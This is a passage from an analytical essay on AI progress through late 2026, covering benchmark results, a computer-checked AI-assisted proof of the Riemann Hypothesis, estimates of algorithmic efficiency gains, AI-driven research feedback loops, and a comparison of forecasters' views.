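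Astra's score also depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The 37-point difference is larger than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra. Comparing 0.5% with 62.7% is therefore a fairer test of progress in the models than comparing 0.5% with 99.9%, though 99.9% is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools could get.

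Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, rose similarly. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of 50 problems. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. But the problems had changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) corrected errors affecting 42% of problems across the whole benchmark and left 43 in Tier 4.

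A faulty problem can make a correct answer count as wrong, so the old scores were probably too low. If, at worst, 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so the 5% score would correspond to about 9% on a sound test. Correcting the problems therefore explains only a small part of the rise.

The same models can appear to have completed a jump in capability on an easy test while only starting to improve on a harder one. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy game that requires long planning, to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with Astra winning 98%. But Mantell and Stewart report in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that at the highest difficulty, Astra won only 17% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, while the other models won almost none and the best human players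 win about 85%.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The strongest candidate for a leap by threshold comes from mathematics. The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) have a real part of 1/2, except for an easily described set. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the hypothesis one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

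In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed but found a new result about the distribution of primes, which Anthropic published with a version that a computer could check. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result a major advance in the subject but said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier.

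On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the result is for a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described related work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI had written its result in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Buckmaster had checked three results in Lean and held back a fourth because its check wasn't complete.

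In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI had checked many of them in Lean and warned that the others could contain errors. On 20 November, Alpöge published a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

### What has been checked

A computer-checked proof can still mislead. The theorem in the code might differ subtly from the famous one, the proof might rely on an extra assumption, or the checking software might have a bug. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed these dangers in turn. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.)

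The official statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same raw proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that its theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

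According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The result also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, but not every broader version mathematicians have proposed.

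Within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a far shorter version of the proof, at about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it on 26 November (Techno-Science, *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). This makes a hidden error even less likely, because the checkers have now accepted versions of very different lengths.

Human understanding is much further behind. Alpöge said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that the length was a joke and that much of the material was unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages. Rubinstein is writing an account of the ideas with help from several AI models. His second draft is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of some intermediate results.

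HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University expects the proof to satisfy him, because the computer checks far more strictly than he does, but he says he has yet to do the work of understanding it. It also reports that Martin Bridson, the Clay institute's president, called the announcement historic and the road to real understanding long and difficult. The institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so the listing is not evidence of a flaw in the proof.

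### Does the proof count as a leap?

The proof meets most of the conditions for a leap by threshold. The problem is important, and mathematicians had named it long before any computer could attempt it. The success rate matters less than it does for ordinary work, because a theorem needs only one correct proof.

Measuring how early the proof came is harder, because a problem that goes from unsolved to solved has no yearly rate of progress. Earlier expectations give only a rough idea. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* mentions forecasters who expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might solve it by 2050.

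Another mathematician released his own proof at about the same time. It took him more than a decade and, according to Landymore, is under 1,000 pages long. If it is correct, conventional methods were closer to solving the problem than these dates suggest.

Claude's share of the leap is less clear. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a replacement, a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and, by his account, supplied the crucial steps and "far outpaced me" near the end. He also says he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts. The November proof therefore differed from the August attempt in more than the model, because an expert had also brought a promising idea to it.

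Lean may have made the threshold easier to cross. Because it checks proofs reliably, a developer can run a huge number of attempts and keep whichever one works. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a crucial step on each independent attempt. Over ten thousand attempts, its chance of success is about 1%. For a better model with a one-in-ten-thousand chance per attempt, it is about 63%. Both models would score zero on an ordinary test. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows how an improvement too small for most benchmarks to detect could lead to a proof of a famous theorem.

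The results also came too close together to be one lucky find. Mowshowitz reports in his Thanksgiving round-up of AI news that Anthropic has also proved that VP is not equal to VNP, and that Google has begun to produce proofs too. The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. Within months, research problems with checkable answers went from mostly out of reach to sometimes solvable. That is a leap in capability even if the underlying models improved smoothly, and it happened in the field where checking is most reliable.

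### Work that is harder to check

Epoch AI tested the same generation of models on its own work, giving six models 11 realistic tasks that included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The leading models handled coding and data analysis fairly well but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Models with freely available parameters struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

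OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows similar unevenness inside one company. By October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers who work on post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind the latest Astra models. The weaknesses aren't limited to research judgment, because writing code to run finished models is programming, which is usually the models' strongest field.

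OpenAI's figures do show fast improvement.

| Human time for the research task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate must have at least doubled in seven months. Drawing a line through the two rows of each column, on a scale like METR's, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every five months. The estimate is rough, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

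Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He seems to be right about the level of ability, since the two-hour horizon in October is far below the 12 hours METR estimated for a model released in February, although the tasks and scoring differ. The pace of improvement depends on the success rate used to measure it. At 50%, growth in OpenAI's figures is only a little slower than in METR's. At 80%, Naam finds that the horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Both can be true if agents have begun to complete some long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

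For many employers, dependability matters more, because someone has to find and repair the failures. This may help explain why output grows less than activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

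## How much of the progress is due to compute rather than better methods?

A model can improve because its developer used more compute or used the same amount more effectively. The forecast attributes gains to the chips, so it matters how much of the past improvement came from them. Researchers can't work this out from the losses of OpenAI's models without compute figures, so they compare many models to estimate algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls.

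### Why the estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold

The simplest way to measure progress in methods is to pick a fixed target and track how much compute it takes to reach it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got a similar rate from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that efficiency improved 2.83-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period, according to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

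A newer estimate uses the method behind the ECI. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used a single training recipe. The average was 0.168. They then subtracted the contribution of compute from the scores of the leading models and found that b had risen by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would require its logarithm to rise by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which is a sixfold increase.

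The estimated yearly efficiency gain depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20-fold. A lower k means that compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Across the three generations, plausible estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It measures catching up, meaning how little compute a later developer needs to match a level already reached, and it includes post-training. Catching up can be easier than leading because a small model can learn from a larger model's answers, and the larger model's compute isn't counted in the small model's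 total. Ho and colleagues left such models out. A reader on LessWrong called MIRI's figure an overestimate, partly because developers tune later models more closely to the benchmarks.

| What the estimate measures | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | about 2.5-fold |
| Pretraining of language models | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Capability of leading models on many benchmarks | to 2025 | about 6-fold (1 to 50) |
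| Catching up with an existing level | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms, which is consistent with Patel and Han's experiments. For the leading models, which are the subject of the forecast, an estimated gain of 3- to 10-fold a year seems reasonable. The catch-up figure is a better guide to how soon others can copy those models.

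### Adding compute and methods together

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. Researchers calculate its growth by multiplying the growth in actual compute by the efficiency gain from better methods. Hardware gives about 1.4 times as much calculation per dollar each year, so if methods become 3 times as efficient, a developer on a fixed budget has about 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times as much effective compute. A leading developer also spends more every year. If its training compute grows fivefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold with the same efficiency gain.

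Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each source's share of the progress is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor. In the first row of the table, better methods account for ln 3/ln 15, or 41%, of the progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute if training compute grows 5-fold | Share of the progress from methods | Effective compute if training compute grows 1.4-fold |
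|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 41% | 4.2-fold |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 53% | 8.4-fold |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 59% | 14-fold |

Compute and methods have therefore contributed about equally, which is consistent with Ho and colleagues' own figures. The leading models gained 0.55 capability units a year, and better methods would have added an estimated 0.3 or so with no extra compute. But the range for that estimate is 0.1 to 0.5, so methods could account for anything from a fifth to nine-tenths of the progress.

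If spending stopped growing, as Nesov expects after 2028, progress would continue at half to two-thirds of its former speed (last column). This assumes that developers would keep finding better methods just as quickly with far less new compute.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by changing one feature of a small modern language model at a time, such as the algorithm that adjusts its parameters, and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern design 21.7 times as efficient as its predecessor from before 2017, but with all the features combined it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after the researchers added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was under 100-fold, far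 below 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they increased the scale. They compared the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more training. Extending the two curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the compute budget the team uses for 2023, gives a 352-fold gap. Replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Hoffmann's multiplies the gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct.

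This means measured efficiency can rise every year without anyone inventing a new method. The team's example is a mixture-of-experts Transformer, in which each token passes through only part of the network. If its developer keeps training it on more compute, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. All of the growth relative to the LSTM comes from using more compute, even though it looks like exponential progress in methods.

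The exact multipliers are uncertain because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't include changes in data or anything developed after 2023. But the gap between the two designs had already widened within the measured range, so the general finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

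Chips also help researchers discover methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes work by a University of Chicago team, which found that developing and validating the largest past advances took a lot of compute. An idea that improves results only at scale looks unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory with few chips might discard it.

Some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs, and researchers disagree about how much this matters if compute stops growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the issue with invented numbers. Mixture of experts might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP but 4-fold in a run of 10^25. Someone who measures the benefit after years of growth in compute would credit the method with a 4-fold gain, but a developer with a fixed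 stock of chips would have gained less.

Davidson then describes a comparison that a company might make in practice. It trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains another model with the new methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this is about three-quarters of the 3.3-fold gain.

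He concludes that the correction is small, because companies probably compare their methods with those of a few months earlier, when their training runs weren't much smaller. This is a guess about private measurements, and he asks companies to publish the data that would test it. The argument also doesn't apply to the 22,000-fold estimate, which spans a decade of growth in compute. The table's last column is therefore best read as an upper limit, since slower growth in compute would probably slow improvement in methods too.

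### Do smaller models catch up?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues instead that size matters less than the forecast assumes, because smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. For example, DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4 on science questions with far less compute. But a new small model that beats an old large one shows only that methods have improved. To show that compute no longer matters, the small model would have to match a large one built with the same methods, but Zhang and colleagues found that larger open models kept a clear advantage over small ones.

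*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It compares a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with a leader whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year), so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the leader. The loss follows Hoffmann's scaling law, with an exponent of 0.155. With these values, the part of the loss above the floor changes as follows.

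| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

The difference between the leader and the small developer peaks after a little over three years. It then shrinks, even though the leader spends vastly more, because the leader has almost no reducible loss left to remove while the small developer is still making progress. The same diminishing returns make the leader's own gains smaller every year, which supports the forecast of small steps.

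The last column gives the opposite impression. The small developer's reducible loss is 1.8 times the leader's after three years and 19 times after fifteen. If errors on each step of a long task were proportional to this loss, the leader's model could by then complete tasks 19 times as long. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that this is a general problem. On any measure with a ceiling, such as benchmark accuracy, two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates must eventually converge, but on measures without one, such as time horizon, the leader usually keeps or extends its advantage.

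Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Once a cheap model gets nearly all of them right, she has little reason to pay for a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project at an acceptable risk of failure, and each improvement in the leading model lets him hand over a longer one.

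Convergence also requires the small developer to benefit from new methods as much as the leader does. Gundlach's later experiments are evidence against this. His team found that methods had improved efficiency at 10^16 FLOP only about 20-fold in a decade, or 1.35-fold a year. If the small developer gained at that rate instead of 2.8-fold, the difference after ten years would be about 0.30 rather than 0.09. The result therefore depends heavily on how much the small developer gains from new methods, although this case is extreme because $1,000 already bought about 10^20 FLOP at the start.

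The model also assumes that everyone trains on the same kind of data and only tries to predict it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning or for AI systems that learn from data they generate themselves, because these can acquire skills that human text doesn't contain. The result also might not hold in direct competition, where a slight edge can decide who wins. The model doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which leading developers now rely on heavily.

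Real-world evidence on whether cheaper or smaller models are catching up with the best ones is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best models overall and the best ones priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply by 2025. In a comparison by number of parameters instead of price, the gap seemed constant or even growing. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the work, describes the data as suggestive but sparse. MMLU-Pro is also a poor test of convergence, because the best models were already close to the maximum score.

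### When AI does the research

If AI systems do more of the research themselves, methods could improve much faster than they have so far. Better methods produce a more capable model, which adds to the company's research effort and helps it find still better methods. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

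The strength of the loop is the percentage by which efficiency improves further after each 1% improvement. If it is 0.5, a 1% gain leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. If it is 0.9, the total is 10%. At 1, the successive gains stay the same size, and above 1 they grow. A loop below 1 still speeds up progress, but it needs growing outside inputs to keep going.

The strength is the product of three quantities:

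- the growth in efficiency for a given growth in research effort;
- the increase in capability for a given gain in efficiency;
- the increase in research effort for a given gain in capability.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the second at 6.5 ECI points of capability each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for a tenfold increase. The loop therefore reaches a strength of 1 when each ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

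Cunningham and colleagues have no direct measurement of the third quantity, so they estimate it roughly from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point (ln 4/16 = 0.087), which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive. The researchers conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

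The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how many ECI points better methods add each year. Cunningham and colleagues' values imply about seven. Ho and colleagues' central estimate converts to about 6.5, which would raise the threshold only to 17%. But their full range, from 0.1 to 0.5 capability units a year, would put the threshold anywhere between 10% and 50%. A return of 9% per point would almost meet a 10% threshold.

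### Chips as the bottleneck

The estimate of 9% is probably too high, because research takes compute as well as people's time. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running the experiment still takes compute.

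Suppose a project takes ten days, six for thinking and coding and four for running experiments on a fixed set of chips. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 days, so research goes just over twice as fast. Even if thinking and coding took no time, research would be only 2.5 times as fast. AI could raise this limit by choosing more informative experiments or finding ones that need less compute. Economists have tried to measure how far extra research labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

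By a rough calculation, this could reduce the strength of the loop from 0.56 to 0.19. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If, as they assume, an input's share of spending reflects its importance, making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)), or about 3% per ECI point.

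The technology writer Ramez Naam holds a similar view. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A loop with a strength of 0.19 would need to be about 5 times stronger, so the share of research that depends on compute could explain much of the difference between Naam's estimate and Cunningham's. Naam interprets OpenAI's data as evidence of how weak the loop is, and he sees diminishing returns behind the laboratories' most impressive numbers. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

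If experiments are the bottleneck, AI-assisted research makes Nvidia's chips more important. Laboratories would need chips to test new ideas as they came faster, so progress would depend on how quickly they could add hardware. Better models also earn more money, which pays for more chips. This could add to the acceleration, although Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly.

### What the laboratories report

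The loop seems to be getting stronger, judging by the companies' own figures, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collect. Anthropic reported that the number of lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with human researchers' decisions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

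None of these figures directly measures the rate of progress. Lines of code and compute are inputs to research, and a 100-fold rise can start from a tiny share. The fourfold gain in productivity is the engineers' own estimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. The test of research decisions comes closest to measuring judgement, which other evaluations have found to be a weakness. But making a good choice at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project.

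The sharper fall in OpenAI's losses in 2026 could be an early effect of the loop or, as gw suggested, of a research backlog. Capability scores should eventually help distinguish between these explanations. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed, so a single alarm would be weak evidence.

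### A spurt or a lasting acceleration

The loop could also cause a leap that doesn't last. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on a GPU. If kernels already use 50% of a chip's potential, AI can at most double their efficiency, however good it becomes at writing them. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by 49.5%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement.

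Such a spurt could still produce a result many months ahead of the trend, which would be enough to refute a forecast of no leaps. A spurt would be most likely in work that a program can check, such as speeding up code or proving theorems. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in these fields than across the whole economy. Training methods that take months and thousands of chips to evaluate would improve more slowly.

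In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

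## How have forecasts of incremental progress fared?

METR's forecasters won't know until 2029 how well they did, but METR has since reported an acceleration at one company. In November 2026 it published a study of Anthropic, which had given METR's staff extensive access. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes the main finding in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*: as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. If capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, that doubling is part of the way to the tripling that the median expert considered 20% likely.

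Ball also relays two objections. The first is that Anthropic redacted much of the data in the public version, so outsiders can't check the finding. The second is that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to have grown even faster than its models' capabilities. If that spending explains the acceleration, hardware matters as much as the forecast assumes, but progress has not been steady.

### Who expects a slowdown

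Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 2026 panel had 12 members, including the scaling sceptic Sara Hooker. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021 but finds that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

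The panel also doubts the returns on this investment, writing that AI "is not yet paying its way". The public may resist building more AI data centers, which Constantin says US voters had just rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The panel's view supports the forecast less than that headline suggests. Longer reasoning takes more inference compute, so it doesn't reduce the need for chips. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 conclusions, the last of which is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five if the pace continues. The panel also published its report 12 days before OpenAI released losses showing that pretraining had improved sharply in 2026.

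Toby Ord, whose argument about rising costs appears earlier, forecast a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Epoch AI's index doesn't show the 2026 slowdown. This is only weak evidence against his view, because he had warned that scores might keep rising as developers spent more on each answer. A fair test would hold the cost per task constant. He also allows that someone may find a new way to scale.

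Gary Marcus goes further and rejects the claim that scaling will bring steady accuracy gains. His *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* lists technology leaders who he says have lost faith in pure scaling, including Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. His main evidence is a talk in which Altman bet that there is another architecture to find that will improve on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM.

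Altman's remark is poor evidence for small steps. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the Transformer needed 352 times less compute than the LSTM at 2023 scale. At Cunningham's rate of 6.5 ECI points for each factor of e in effective compute, a gain that large would add about 38 points, or more than two and a half years of progress at the recent pace. The full advantage might appear only after years of further scaling, as it did with the Transformer. Still, someone who thinks progress depends on finding such an architecture should expect a stall followed by a leap.

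Marcus also points out that, as he always predicted, scaling has not produced human-level general AI. That is true so far, but the forecast is about large leaps in capability, which don't require reaching human level at everything.

Sutskever's view that an age of research has replaced the age of scaling also allows for leaps in capability, because discoveries come at unpredictable times. OpenAI's falling losses are some evidence against his claim that the age of scaling is over, although the company credits long-term research as well as compute.

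In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks Sutskever was early in some ways. Coding agents now make experiments so much easier that good ideas will matter more than skill in carrying them out. Within a few years, Lambert expects models to be better than any human engineer at running training across many GPUs. This work suits AI because a program can measure the result, for example in tokens per second per GPU.

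But he doesn't expect easier experiments to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Most of the efficiency gains come from using existing chips closer to their limits, and he thinks developers will capture them in a few years. After that, larger gains would require designing chips and models together, which takes longer. He expects much of the near-term progress to come from more inference compute. *Monday AI Radar 18* bets against him, but calls his case that friction will prevent a runaway acceleration the most detailed and persuasive its writer had seen.

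### Who expects faster change

Jakub Pachocki agrees with Lambert that AI will soon take over much of the research on pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he writes that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. He reasons partly by analogy with the sudden run of results in mathematics, and adds that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. In 2025, he told *Nature* only that he expected "substantial progress" in autonomous AI research by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*.

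Pachocki and Lambert disagree about what the automated researchers would find. Automation could produce a leap if many simple, powerful ideas remain undiscovered, but it would mainly make similar models cheaper if most of the remaining improvements are engineering. There is some historical evidence for each view. Hoffmann's advice on model size was simple, yet developers had missed it for two years. But the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, and recognising an idea like that takes a lot of compute. Pachocki concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

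Another of his arguments is hard to test. He expects the loss to fall more slowly as it approaches its unknown floor, but thinks each small reduction will then bring a larger leap in intelligence. On this view, a slowdown in the loss wouldn't count against a leap in capability, so only direct tests of capability could show whether he was right.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about the near term within a year. *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) identified continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, as a huge bottleneck. That December, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". He argued that training models on checkable tasks would be a dead end if developers were close to a system that learned as people do.

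By November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months (essay quoted by Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He also predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

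The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to predict when AI will reach a more specific milestone, the "automated coder". This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need. In its August 2026 update, the group reported that its expected dates had moved slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

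The table sorts these positions by claim. A dash means that the person takes no clear position in the works above.

| Forecaster | The hardware will keep coming | Accuracy rises steadily with compute | No large leaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 panel | Doubts it, because of cost | Doubts it without better methods | Rejects it if the pace lasts |
| Ord | Accepts it, at rapidly rising cost | Accepts it, with worsening returns | Accepts it unless a new way to scale appears |
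| Marcus | Thinks the spending is unjustified | Rejects it | Accepts it for current designs |
| Sutskever | – | Doubts that scale is enough | – |
| Lambert | Expects demand to keep growing | Accepts it, with large efficiency gains | Accepts it for general ability, but not for engineering |
| Pachocki | Accepts it | Accepts it, and expects faster gains | Rejects it |
| Patel | – | – | Rejects it |
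| AI Futures Project | – | Ties capability to effective compute | Rejects it |

Only Ord and Lambert come close to accepting the whole forecast, but neither expects a steady pace. Ord expects slower progress, and Lambert expects a burst of improvement in engineering.

### Forecasts that were too low

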